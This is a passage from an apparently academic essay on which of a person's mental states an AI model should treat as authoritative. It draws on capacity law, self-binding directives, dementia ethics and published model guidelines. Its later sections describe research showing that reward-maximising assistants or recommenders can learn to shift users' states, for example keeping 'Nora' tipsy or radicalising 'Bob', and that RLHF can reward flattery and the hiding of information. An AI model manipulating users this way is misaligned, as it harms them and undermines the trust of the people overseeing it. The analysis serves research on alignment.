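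Defenders of behavioural welfare economics can reply that they don't need an inner rational agent. Bernheim, for example, corrects mistakes without assuming that people have a complete set of preferences. Fumagalli defends a theory on which preferences can count even if they are partly inconsistent and not fully informed. He also notes that some apparent inconsistencies disappear when we describe the options more precisely. "Cake when it is the first thing I see" and "cake after I have walked past the fruit" could be different options for the diner.

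This is a good reply to the claim that all correction assumes a rational agent inside the person. The assistant can correct Nora when she misreads a balance sheet, even if she has no complete ranking of everything she might do with her money. But a theory that allows only such corrections will often leave her undecided. A designer who wants the assistant to act will then be tempted to add something else to the theory, and may call its effect another correction.

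### Checks on the designer

Designers have to choose the components of an idealized self, but they can make those choices easier to criticize. They could start by writing down each component and the reason for it. "Nora reads the accounts, because she wants a share in the restaurant as it really is" is a claim about the facts she needs. "Nora is calm, because panic makes her think that a loss is certain" is a prediction about her, which the assistant could test. "Nora is calm, because people should keep their feelings out of financial decisions" is a view about how to live. Writing out the reasons would prevent a view about how to live from being mistaken for a prediction about Nora.

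The list won't reveal assumptions its author hasn't noticed. A designer who assumes that an idealized person thinks alone may never write "without consulting her family". The list also won't show whether the reasons given are sincere. Someone who wants users to save more could add dispassion for that purpose, then justify it by citing the harm panic does.

Designers could also vary the components and report which verdicts change. In the table, a positive score counts for the action and a negative score counts against it. The scores for the small loan and the bet are invented, like those for the investment.

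| Possible action | Accounts only | Accounts and vividness | Accounts and dispassion | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest her savings | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Lend her friend a small sum | +2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Bet her savings on a horse | −9 | −10 | −8 | −9 |

The verdicts on the loan and the bet don't depend on the choice between vividness and dispassion, so the assistant can rely on them more. The verdict on the investment does depend on that choice, and the assistant should say so instead of choosing a column. Counting the columns as votes would be a mistake, because a designer could outvote vividness by adding three slightly different kinds of dispassion.

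This check cannot detect anything that all the versions share. Every column is based on the assumption that Nora has read the accounts, although she may regard checking them as disloyal. The same person may also have predicted all the scores. If that person sees thrift in everyone's true self, the scores in every column will be skewed towards the bank. Asking people with different moral and political views to make the predictions separately would reveal some of this bias, but not the assumptions they all share.

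Finally, the designer could let Nora choose or veto the components, preferably before a decision is due. That would give her own meta-preferences some force and let her reject a component that the designer thought harmless. She should also be able to change her mind when she sees what a component does. If she learns that dispassion would make her give up something she treasures, Carlsmith would count this as a legitimate reason to reconsider dispassion.

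However, if she sees the verdicts while she is choosing, she can pick whichever components give the answer she already wants, and her idealized self will never correct her. If she doesn't see them, she may not understand what she is agreeing to. Someone who has learned to put herself last might also veto the component that would let her question that habit. Many people won't choose at all, so if the designer leaves dispassion switched on by default, some users will keep it only for that reason but will be recorded as having chosen it.

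## Rules that draw on more than one state

A designer who can't defend a single reference state for every decision could use different states in different circumstances. Doctors and courts already do this. They follow what a person wants now if she has capacity, and otherwise turn to her earlier or more settled wishes. Roughly,

$$\succ^* \;=\; \begin{cases} \succ_{s(t)} & \text{if she has capacity at time } t,\\[2pt] \succ_{\text{settled}} & \text{if she does not,}\end{cases}$$

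where $\succ_{\text{settled}}$ ranks the options by the wishes and values she held when she could decide for herself.

This rule resolves two difficult cases from earlier. A surgical patient under anaesthetic lacks capacity, so the consent he gave last week still stands. A woman in labour who understands what an epidural is and asks for one can have it, even if she refused it in her birth plan.

### Four abilities

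In England and Wales, the test of capacity comes from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to make it at the time. Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists four abilities, and she counts as unable to decide if she lacks any one of them:

- understanding the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making no choice
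- retaining that information, if only for a short time
- using or weighing it to reach a decision
- communicating the decision by any means

Others must assume she has capacity until someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that she doesn't. They must also take all practicable steps to help her decide, such as explaining things in simple language. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity.

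At 11 pm Nora would probably pass the rule's test. She knows that the money would buy a share in a restaurant and that she could lose it, and she can keep both facts in mind while she types her answer. The rule would then follow her tipsy ranking, just as the current-state view does. After another bottle she might no longer understand that her rent comes out of the same savings, and the rule would follow her settled wishes instead.

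An impairment counts whether it is permanent or temporary, though the sections that define capacity don't mention drink or delirium. Anyone deciding for a person without capacity must consider whether she is likely to regain it, and when. Cardiff University's guidance explains that nobody may decide for her if the decision can wait until then. Suppose an infection makes an elderly man delirious, and he refuses antibiotics and tells his son to sell the house. His doctors have to decide about the antibiotics because they are urgent, but the decision about the house can wait until the fever has passed.

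The formula simplifies what happens when the decision can't wait. Under the Act, the doctors must act in the man's best interests. Among other things, they must consider his past and present wishes and feelings, especially any written statement he made while he had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence him if he had capacity now. To work out what would influence him, they have to imagine him with the capacity he currently lacks. This is a small idealization, because it changes nothing else about him.

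### Judging how a person decides

The capacity test is about how Nora decides, not whether she decides well. The assessor only has to check whether she can follow an explanation and reason from it, so nobody has to say how much a friendship is worth. This may appeal to a designer who worries about writing their own values into an idealized self.

The assessor's values can still influence the result, because the assessor has to choose which consequences are relevant to the decision. One assessor might ask only whether Nora understands that she could lose her savings, while another might also ask whether she understands what a refusal would do to her friend.

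It is also hard to tell whether someone can't weigh a fact or has weighed it and given it little importance. In a case described below, a woman with bipolar disorder stops taking a drug during manic episodes because it makes her gain weight. She may fully understand that the drug would calm her. An assessor who thinks being calm obviously matters more than avoiding weight gain will be inclined to say she can't weigh the information.

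*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes capacity as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values. This test is more personal because it compares the woman's choice with her own priorities. But the assessor then has to know which of her values are fundamental. If those values change with her mood, the assessor needs a reference state to identify them.

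Another problem is that the assistant applies the test only when Nora's request looks unwise. If she were tipsy and asked it to move money into her savings, it probably wouldn't ask whether she understood the consequences. A designer could reduce this bias by having the assistant check every large transfer she requests after drinking, whether the money is going into or out of her savings.

The designer's values can influence the decision most when Nora fails the test. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* doesn't define "best interests" because, according to its official notes, the Act covers so many kinds of decision. Whoever decides for Nora therefore has to weigh her past wishes against her present ones without a formula.

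Even so, a capacity test is easier to challenge than a prediction about an idealized self. If an assessor says that Nora has forgotten about the rent, Nora can refute this by talking about the rent.

The threshold creates its own problem. If the evidence makes it 51% likely that Nora has capacity, her tipsy ranking decides the matter, but at 49% it is only one consideration among several. A sip of wine could move her across the threshold while hardly changing how well she was thinking.

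### Directives that bind a later self

Some people know that they will refuse help when they need it. A *self-binding directive*, also called a Ulysses contract, is a document in which someone asks doctors to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she refuses at the time. In Greek myth, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them.

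*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding directives were a good idea. Among the 565 who explained their answers clearly, 82% were in favour, 12% were against and the rest were ambivalent. In this group, 89% of supporters said that illness distorted their thinking, and 40% of opponents said that their thinking when unwell was valid.

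Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Most respondents were probably fairly well when they answered. The survey is good evidence that many people, when well, want these directives, but it can't show that the well state should have authority over the ill one.

In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first case report of such a directive in use. "Jessica", a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, was about to start a new job and feared losing it if she became manic. In 2021 she wrote that she needed to be in hospital if she became psychotically manic. She described the document as "me being my best friend, and me being my own carer".

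Jessica endorsed the document when the next episode began. As the mania grew, she rejected it, saying that she had written it while depressed and that her present wishes should count. After doctors detained her and she recovered, she endorsed it again.

Her objection was partly right. The psychiatrist and facilitator helping her had postponed a drafting meeting because her mood was low. She still had capacity, but she found it hard to imagine recovering. They were therefore applying a higher standard than the law requires, with the aim of what Stephenson and colleagues call an "authentic approach to decision-making". The final document recorded that her thinking had cleared, and a psychiatrist had assessed her capacity, so the doctors who later read it could check her complaint.

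Stephenson and colleagues take Jessica's earlier request and later approval as support for overriding her in between. Jessica knew more when she gave her approval than when she made the request. She had been through an assessment that she found frightening, with police and many strangers in her home, and she still wanted doctors to follow the plan. The only change she asked for was that they call the police if necessary rather than automatically. One could object that she was well both times, so she was bound to agree with herself and her approval adds no weight against what she wanted when manic. But the approval shows that she still held her preference when well after experiencing what the plan involved, though it doesn't prove that the well state defines her values.

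It is still one case, and Jessica was keen to publicise it. At least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis, and only two of them, both from a team with links to the project, used her directive.

The law on self-binding varies. Scholten and colleagues report that the Netherlands has explicit rules, under which an independent doctor must confirm that the writer has capacity and the directive must set a maximum length of treatment. Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, which is a long time in a manic episode. A Dutch interview study with the same main title as their paper, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, notes that the rules have existed since 2008 but very few people have completed a directive.

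England and Wales have no such rules. The Mental Health Act 2025 requires health bodies to help people write "advance choice documents", but these apply only when the writer lacks capacity. The charity Rethink Mental Illness expects the Act's main terms to take effect over ten years, starting in 2027 at the earliest.

Under the capacity rule, Nora could cancel the instruction she gave at breakfast to put her savings off limits after dark, because when she is tipsy at 11 pm she can still understand what she is doing. The instruction would protect her only once she was too drunk to pass the capacity test. Many people with bipolar disorder would also like protection sooner, with treatment beginning at the first warning signs. They may still have capacity then, and Gergel and colleagues identify treating them at that stage as the main worry about self-binding.

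Nora could ask for a weaker rule that lets her cancel the instruction at any time but delays the cancellation until the next morning. Her earlier self would then bind her for one night, and she could still correct the assistant soon afterwards.

### Dementia and the values a person has lost

Jessica recovered and could say what she thought of her treatment, but most people with dementia won't regain the abilities they have lost, so nobody can ask them later. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) describes Ms. Bell, who used to think it important to keep certain heirlooms in the family. She now has fairly advanced dementia and gives them away to neighbours with joy. Her daughter has to decide whether the old wish still bears on what is good for her mother.

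The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that a patient's interests depend on her present mental capacities, so it makes no sense to protect her privacy or dignity if she can no longer care about them. Franklin-Hall calls this the *Presentist Model*.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. *Critical interests* are interests in things, such as achievement or loyalty, that people believe make their lives better and think they would be mistaken not to want. Dworkin held that someone who has lost her sense of her life as a whole can no longer form a view about her critical interests, so we should rely on the view she had before.

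Agnieszka Jaworska, also a philosopher, replied that this requirement is too strict. A person can value something without a view of her whole life, as long as she can say what makes it good and accept that she might be wrong. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still do this. In later work, Jaworska required only the capacity to care about something in a sustained way. On Jaworska's view, Ms. Bell's present wishes have authority because she plainly cares about making others happy.

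Franklin-Hall groups Dworkin and Jaworska under the *Status Model*. Both give sole authority to a person's present outlook until she loses a certain ability, and only then consult her former values, but they disagree about which ability that is. The Status Model therefore has the same structure as the capacity rule, with a different threshold. Franklin-Hall raises objections that apply to any rule of this kind.

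Suppose that at 85 Ms. Bell no longer minds what happens to the heirlooms but still cares about other things. On Jaworska's later view, her old wish is then irrelevant. If at 88 she can't care about anything, the old wish matters again. Keeping the heirlooms would stop being good for her and later become good for her again, which is strange. The importance of an old commitment, such as one to a church, would also oddly depend on whether the person still cares about something unrelated.

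His alternative, the *Revision Model*, treats each value separately. If a person gives up a value while she can still understand and appreciate why she held it, she has revised it, and her present view replaces the old one. If illness has removed that understanding, she hasn't revised the value. He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who wrote that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Her old value still counts, alongside whatever she cares about now.

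| View | What bears on Ms. Bell's good |
|---|---|
| Dresser | Her present joy in giving |
| Dworkin | Her former wish, if she has lost her sense of her life as a whole, plus her pleasure |
| Jaworska | Her present concerns, while she can still care about something |
| Franklin-Hall | Her present concerns, and her former wish if she can no longer understand it |

The Revision Model avoids the problem of a wish that disappears and returns, but it leaves the daughter with two sets of values to weigh. Franklin-Hall suggests that she imagine her mother as she was just before the dementia, watching her later life with sympathy, and ask what this earlier Ms. Bell would want if she were about to take the place of her impaired self. He acknowledges that this resembles Railton's informed adviser and may seem to favour the past. It also shares a problem with Railton's theory, because the earlier Ms.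 Bell might find her later life so diminished that she misjudged it.

The model needs some idealization to settle Nora's case. At 11 pm she can still understand why she wanted to keep her savings, which suggests that she has changed her mind and so favours the restaurant. But Franklin-Hall is concerned with stable changes, and he takes a person's authentic view to be what she values on reflection, in a "calm and collected state", so an evening's enthusiasm may not count as a revision.

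### A patient who could switch states

In a case reported in the Netherlands in 2004, doctors could choose which state to consult. A man with severe Parkinson's disease had electrodes in his brain whose stimulation let him move about but left him manic and unable to make sound decisions. Without it, he was clear-headed but bedridden. The doctors found no setting that relieved his symptoms without causing mania. They turned the stimulator off, judged that he had the capacity to decide, and asked him how he wanted to live. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

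Under the capacity rule, the man's choice in one state had authority, and he chose to spend his life in the other. This isn't contradictory, because a person can be the best judge of his life while in a state he would hate to live in. But it shows that knowing which state a person should decide in doesn't tell us which state is worth living in.

One could object that the man was a poor judge with the stimulator off too, since someone who can't leave his bed may accept anything that lets him move. The doctors could reply that his immobility was one of the things he had to evaluate, much as labour pain is for a woman considering an epidural. He would probably also have chosen stimulation while manic. If so, his choice was the same in both states, and the doctors didn't have to decide between them. They still had to ask him with the stimulator off, because otherwise they couldn't have known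 that his choice didn't depend on the mania.

Once the stimulator was on, the man lacked the capacity to reconsider his choice. If his doctors wanted to know a year later whether he still agreed with it, they would have to switch the stimulator off, which would make him bedridden again.

### A parliament of Nora's states

The capacity rule gives one state the whole decision. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a way to share power. A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. Muehlhauser and Williamson propose something similar for extrapolated versions of a person, but delegates can also represent Nora's ordinary states.

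If the designer divides 100 delegates in proportion to waking time, rested Nora gets 50, stressed Nora 40 and tipsy Nora 10. Newberry and Ord suggest *proportional chances voting*, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. If the delegates don't reach a bargain, 90 vote to keep the money and 10 vote to invest it, so investing has a 10% chance.

That chance lets the small tipsy delegation bargain. Suppose someone proposes lending the friend a small amount. The scores below compare each outcome with keeping the money, which scores 0. The scores for the loan are invented.

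| Outcome | Rested (50 seats) | Stressed (40 seats) | Tipsy (10 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest for certain | −1 | −4 | +8 |
| A 10% chance of investing | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Make the small loan | 0 | −0.2 | +3 |

Every delegation prefers the loan to the lottery, so they can all agree to vote for it. Unlike averaging Nora's states, this bargain doesn't require a common scale for tipsy and rested points, because each delegation compares the outcomes only on its own scale. If we multiplied all the tipsy scores by three, the tipsy delegates would still accept the loan.

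Strength of preference still matters within each state. If tipsy Nora favoured investing by 40 points and the loan by 3, a 10% chance of investing would be worth 4 points to her, more than the loan, so her delegates would refuse the deal. But she couldn't gain seats by wanting the restaurant more. Newberry and Ord consider this an advantage, because a theory that assigns enormous importance to everything can't dominate the parliament.

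Few people would want a lottery to decide what happens to their savings. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should bargain as if a lottery will follow, but that a plurality vote should actually decide. If the delegates agree on the loan, the loan wins. If they don't, keeping the money wins by 90 votes to 10, and investing has no chance. The tipsy delegates' power therefore depends on the delegates not knowing how the vote works. We can stipulate this for imaginary delegates, but it would be odd to explain to Nora.

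The delegates also have to be good at bargaining. Tipsy Nora might reject any compromise, or give away her vote because she felt fond of everyone. Her delegate has to pursue what she wants with a clear head, which makes the delegate a slightly idealized version of her. So the parliament does idealize each state's reasoning, but it doesn't change the state's priorities.

A parliament that votes on each question separately can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the three states have equal numbers of seats and rank the options as follows, with stressed Nora ranking the loan last because she dreads asking a friend for money back.

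| State | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Lend | Keep | Invest |
| Stressed | Keep | Invest | Lend |
| Tipsy | Invest | Lend | Keep |

A majority prefers lending to keeping, another prefers keeping to investing, and a third prefers investing to lending. Whoever chose which pair to vote on could influence the outcome. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this defect. Letting the delegates consider many decisions together would reduce it and allow trades, such as giving up the restaurant in return for more evenings out. But a parliament that considered every decision in Nora's life at once would be far too complicated to use.

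### Who sets the seats

Newberry and Ord have a principled way to allocate seats, because they can base it on a person's confidence in each moral theory. Waking time doesn't measure confidence, so allocating seats by it lacks this justification. If the designer uses a different basis, the result changes, even though Nora's preferences stay the same.

| Basis for the seats | Tipsy share | Chance of investing without a bargain |
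|---|---|---|
| Waking time | 10% | 10% |
| Equal seats for each waking state | 33% | 33% |
| Occasions when her friend asks for money, if six in ten come when she is tipsy | 60% | 60% |
| Waking time, excluding states without capacity, if wine has removed hers | 0% | 0% |

If every state gets an equal number of seats, each state's share also depends on how finely the designer divides the states. Splitting the rested state in two would cut the tipsy state's share to a quarter. If seats were based on waking time, the tipsy state's share would stay at 10%.

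The designer could set the number of seats, as with Naik and Reck's weights, by the probability that each state reveals what Nora really values. She might give tipsy Nora few seats because wine makes people overlook risks, or more than 10 because Nora thinks most honestly about her friends after a drink. Each state then counts as evidence of Nora's values, and someone still has to judge how good that evidence is. If every state instead helps make up her values, there is no such probability to estimate, and the seats are shares of power.

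Nora could allocate the seats herself, but her choice would depend on which state she was in, as her meta-preferences do. A parliament can't settle the allocation by voting, because its delegates would need seats before they could vote. Newberry and Ord also admit that specifying the approach fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

As a practical compromise, Nora could set the seats on an ordinary day and review them at fixed times, with a guaranteed minimum for each waking state. The minimum prevents one state from leaving the others without seats, but the designer chooses it rather than Nora. Someone who regards her drunken self as an enemy would have reason to object to it.

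### The value of waiting until morning

Often the assistant doesn't have to choose between Nora's states tonight, because it can ask her again tomorrow. Suppose investing is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2 to her, and keeping the money is worth 0. Waiting until morning loses 0.5, perhaps because the friend offers slightly worse terms, but it shows the assistant which value is right. The assistant then invests if the value is +2 and keeps the money if it is −2.

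$$\begin{aligned}
\text{invest now:}\quad & 0.5(2) + 0.5(-2) = 0\\
\text{refuse:}\quad & 0\\
\text{wait:}\quad & 0.5(2) + 0.5(0) - 0.5 = +0.5
\end{aligned}$$

Waiting is best because it lets Nora keep the possible gain while avoiding the possible loss. More generally, suppose investing has a probability $p$ of gaining her $G$ and otherwise loses her $L$, and waiting costs $c$. Waiting then beats both alternatives if

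$$c < pG \quad\text{and}\quad c < (1-p)L.$$

With Nora's numbers, both limits are 1. If the delay reduced the value by 1.2, waiting would be worth $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, and the assistant would do better to decide tonight. Waiting also has less advantage over deciding tonight when the assistant is already fairly sure. If investing had a 90% chance of being worth +2, investing now would be worth $0.9(2) - 0.1(2) = 1.6$, and waiting would be worth $0.9(2) - 0.5 = 1.3$.

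Urgency can remove the benefit. If the restaurant's offer lapses at 3 am, waiting until morning amounts to refusing it. Making a woman in labour wait for an epidural until she is free of pain means denying her one. The delirious man's doctors can't delay the antibiotics until he is lucid, because without them he may never be.

The morning may also settle less than the assistant hoped. Suppose that what Nora says at breakfast is right with probability $q$, whichever answer is correct. If she favours investing, the expected value of following her is $2q - 2(1-q) = 4q - 2$. She will favour it half the time, so waiting is worth

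$$0.5(4q - 2) - 0.5 = 2q - 1.5.$$

This is positive only if she is right more than 75% of the time. If her answer is no better than chance, the assistant loses 0.5 and learns nothing.

The calculation assumes that the assistant can learn something by waiting until morning. If tipsy Nora's preference defined her values tonight, the assistant would already know the answer, and waiting would only let her values change before it acted. Anyone who expects to settle the question at breakfast is treating rested Nora's preference as better evidence of her values than tipsy Nora's. The choice of time also matters, because an assistant that waited until next Friday night would probably find Nora tipsy again.

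People with different theories could agree to wait. A defender of the typical state expects Nora to be in it by morning, and a defender of the idealized self expects her to be calmer and to have time to read the accounts. A defender of the current state could object, and so could Nora. Under the Mental Capacity Act, others may postpone a decision for someone who lacks capacity, but Nora probably has it, so a delay she hasn't agreed to overrides her for a night. The assistant should count her annoyance and her loss of control over her own money as harms of waiting. Those harms are much smaller if she has agreed in advance to overnight delays for large transfers.

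Waiting can also become a habit. If Nora is undecided at breakfast after reading the accounts, the assistant could propose another night, and then another, each with a penalty of 0.5. But by then she lacks a way to weigh her friend against her security, and more sleep is unlikely to give her one. The assistant would do better to ask her about the small loan.

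## Which reference states AI systems use

If the assistant asks Nora about the small loan at breakfast and acts on her answer, it has used rested Nora as its reference. Companies that build AI systems also choose reference states, often without saying so, because every source of training data records people in a particular state of mind.

### Clicks, ratings and memories

A video site that trains its recommender on clicks and watch time learns from each viewer's state while watching. Carroll and colleagues point out that such recommenders usually score each step by the engagement at that step, so the reward comes from the viewer's current state. Clicks are only a rough measure of even that state. The office worker who eats the crisps while believing the apple would be better probably also clicks on videos he thinks he shouldn't watch, and the site records only the click.

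Chatbots learn largely through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the annotators are paid strangers, their ratings reflect their own state of mind while they rate. Someone comparing two answers about restaurant investments at work, unlike Nora, has no savings at stake and hasn't been drinking wine. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) add in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* that developers typically merge everyone's feedback into one reward model, which can suppress minority preferences.

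Annotators also judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard RLHF to using a person's final state to judge everything that led up to it. They warn that this can reward a model for winning approval by flattering annotators, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Some assistants store what a user tells them and use it in later conversations. This comes closest to the typical state, but it depends on when the user writes. Suppose Nora sends 60% of her messages when tipsy, 30% when rested and 10% when stressed. An assistant that averaged her views over those messages would get

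$$0.6(8) + 0.3(-1) + 0.1(-4) = +4.1,$$

which strongly favours the restaurant, although her average over waking hours is −1.3. To correct for this, the assistant would have to record when she said each thing and estimate what state she was in.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Written principles can refer to a state of mind that no data source records. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, as it stood in June 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. It refers to the idealized self when it discusses dependence on the AI, where acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but whether her reliance is acceptable changes if she has said she wants to become a better programmer. The test therefore uses her meta-preferences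 where Claude knows them.

For ordinary requests, Anthropic asks Claude to attend to the user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", which belong to her current state. Claude should also attend to her final goals and unstated standards, which usually last longer than one conversation and so are nearer to her typical state. It should consider her long-term flourishing and respect her right to make decisions about her own life. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should try to fix it the way she asked.

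In Nora's case at 11 pm, this suggests that Claude should mention the rent and then respect her decision. But concern for her flourishing is a reason not to simply defer to her, and Anthropic gives no formula for weighing the two. The company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and accepts that this makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. So Nora can't tell from the constitution which of her states will prevail.

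The document also contains a standard that doesn't come from any of the user's own states of mind. To serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them, Claude can draw on "humanity’s accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. Anthropic's examples are that people often see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful. Most users would probably agree, but Anthropic chose the examples, and they apply even to a user who likes being flattered. Joe Carlsmith, who doubted that galaxy Joe could speak for him, wrote significant parts of the document.

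OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revision has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), adds that models should use judgement in unfamiliar situations while "remaining faithful to human direction and oversight".

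Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example about memory from the new version, in which a model helps a user compare job offers. The model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. Its first guess therefore comes from the user's earlier states of mind, and the user can overrule it based on their current one. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed advice on style, reasoning that the right style depends on the user and that a model should judge what they prefer from their feedback and context. However, a model shouldn't infer that a user wants a slanted answer merely because it thinks they would like to hear one.

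According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new guidance tells the model to check with a person if it expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection. This is a modest use of the idealized self, because a prediction about it leads only to a question. But if the model checks with Nora at 11 pm, she will be tipsy when she answers, so her answer may not be one she would endorse on reflection either.

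OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the October revision, explains why the company doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument concerns who should have authority, and it would hold even if OpenAI knew exactly what people would want on reflection.

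These documents state aims that the models may not meet. CNA reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. A model trained partly on annotators' ratings may still behave in ways the annotators rated highly, regardless of what its developer has written about reflection.

### An assistant that can change its judge

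An AI that talks to people every day can also change the state it is supposed to consult. Carroll and colleagues start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an AI's task. It specifies the situations that can arise, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which the AI's actions can alter. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* is

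$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ contains the situations, $\Theta$ the person's possible cognitive states and $\mathcal{A}$ the actions, while $R_\theta$ is, as before, her scoring in state $\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action. Nothing in the definition settles which state should score a given step. A designer who lets the person score each step in whatever state she is in at the time has chosen the *real-time reward*,

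$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$, the *horizon*, is the number of steps the AI plans for.

Suppose that once an hour for five hours, the assistant can either suggest a glass of wine or leave Nora alone. She always accepts, and is then tipsy for the next hour. If the assistant leaves her alone, she is rested in the next hour. Rested Nora scores a suggestion at −3 because she wanted an early night, tipsy Nora scores it at +2, and both score being left alone at 0. If Nora starts the evening rested and the assistant suggests wine every hour, its total is

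$$-3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = +5,$$

compared with 0 for leaving her alone. An assistant that maximizes her momentary satisfaction will therefore get her tipsy and keep her tipsy. Over two hours the plan would lose a point, but over three or more it pays. Nobody has to program the assistant to prefer drunk users.

Carroll and colleagues use a similar example, in which a recommender turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100 and each later one at +100. The researchers compare eight objectives, including the real-time reward. The table applies all eight to Nora's evening.

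| Objective | Who judges each hour | If she starts rested | If she starts tipsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Nora as she is in that hour | Gets her tipsy | Keeps her tipsy |
| Final reward | Nora as she is at the end | Gets her tipsy | Keeps her tipsy |
| Initial reward | Nora as she was at the start | Leaves her alone | Keeps her tipsy |
| Myopic reward | Nora as she is in that hour, ignoring later hours | Leaves her alone | Keeps her tipsy |
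| Natural shifts reward | Nora as she would have been in that hour without the assistant | Leaves her alone | Suggests one more glass, then stops |
| Constrained real-time reward | Nora as she is in that hour, but the assistant may not change how her states develop | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of her, here rested Nora | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
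| ParetoUD | Every version of her, each of whom must do at least as well as if the assistant had done nothing | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |

The final reward is even more dangerous than the real-time reward. An assistant using the final reward would still suggest wine even if it planned only one hour ahead, because by the end of the hour Nora would be tipsy and glad she drank it. Carroll and colleagues match the final reward to standard RLHF and the real-time reward to recommenders. One way of using reward models resembles the initial reward, because the developer learns a person's preferences once and then trains the AI on them. Carroll and colleagues give extrapolated volition as an example of a privileged reward, since it uses the preferences of one special version of the person.

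The last three rows look best here, but they can look worse when the same numbers describe a different evening activity. Suppose the assistant keeps telling Nora to go running. She scores each reminder at −3 while she is unfit, but once she gets fit, she scores them at +2 and is glad the assistant persisted. Many people would want this assistant to continue, but all three objectives would stop it if unfit Nora is the privileged version. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose example can be replaced by a story with identical mathematics in which the influence seems welcome.

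Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, works much like Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, except that it can fall back on inaction when the person's possible selves disagree. It permits an action only if all of them accept the result, then rules out any permitted policy if another permitted policy is better for one self and no worse for any other. *Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction passes the test by construction, so the rule would probably recommend it in many real situations. Inaction is harmless when the alternative is more wine, but less so when the restaurant's offer lapses at 3 am, because doing nothing then decides in favour of the bank.

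A designer could try to solve the problem by making the AI plan less far ahead. An assistant that ignored later hours would leave rested Nora alone. Carroll and colleagues prove that a long horizon is risky in a simplified case with two cognitive states, where the person cannot return to the first after entering the second. If her average score after the change can exceed the best average available without it, every optimal policy will change her once the horizon is long enough. But a short horizon can also reward harmful influence. A system that looks only one step ahead counts the click a clickbait headline gets today but ignores the later loss of readers' trust in the site. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

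Carroll and colleagues' examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it does in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how the AI's actions change the person. Real systems have to learn both, which makes the problem harder.

### Tests on real users

Blair and colleagues tested whether a reward model works better if it learns from people who have been helped to reflect. In their first study, 21 participants from the University of Waterloo judged whether a simulated agent behaved respectfully as it gathered apples among other agents, each with its own orchard. A language model, GPT-3.5, discussed a few examples with each participant, guessing which features of the behaviour mattered to them and suggesting others they might have overlooked. A language model then used the transcript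 to predict that participant's judgements of new examples. For comparison, the researchers built a similar predictor without the reflective dialogue.

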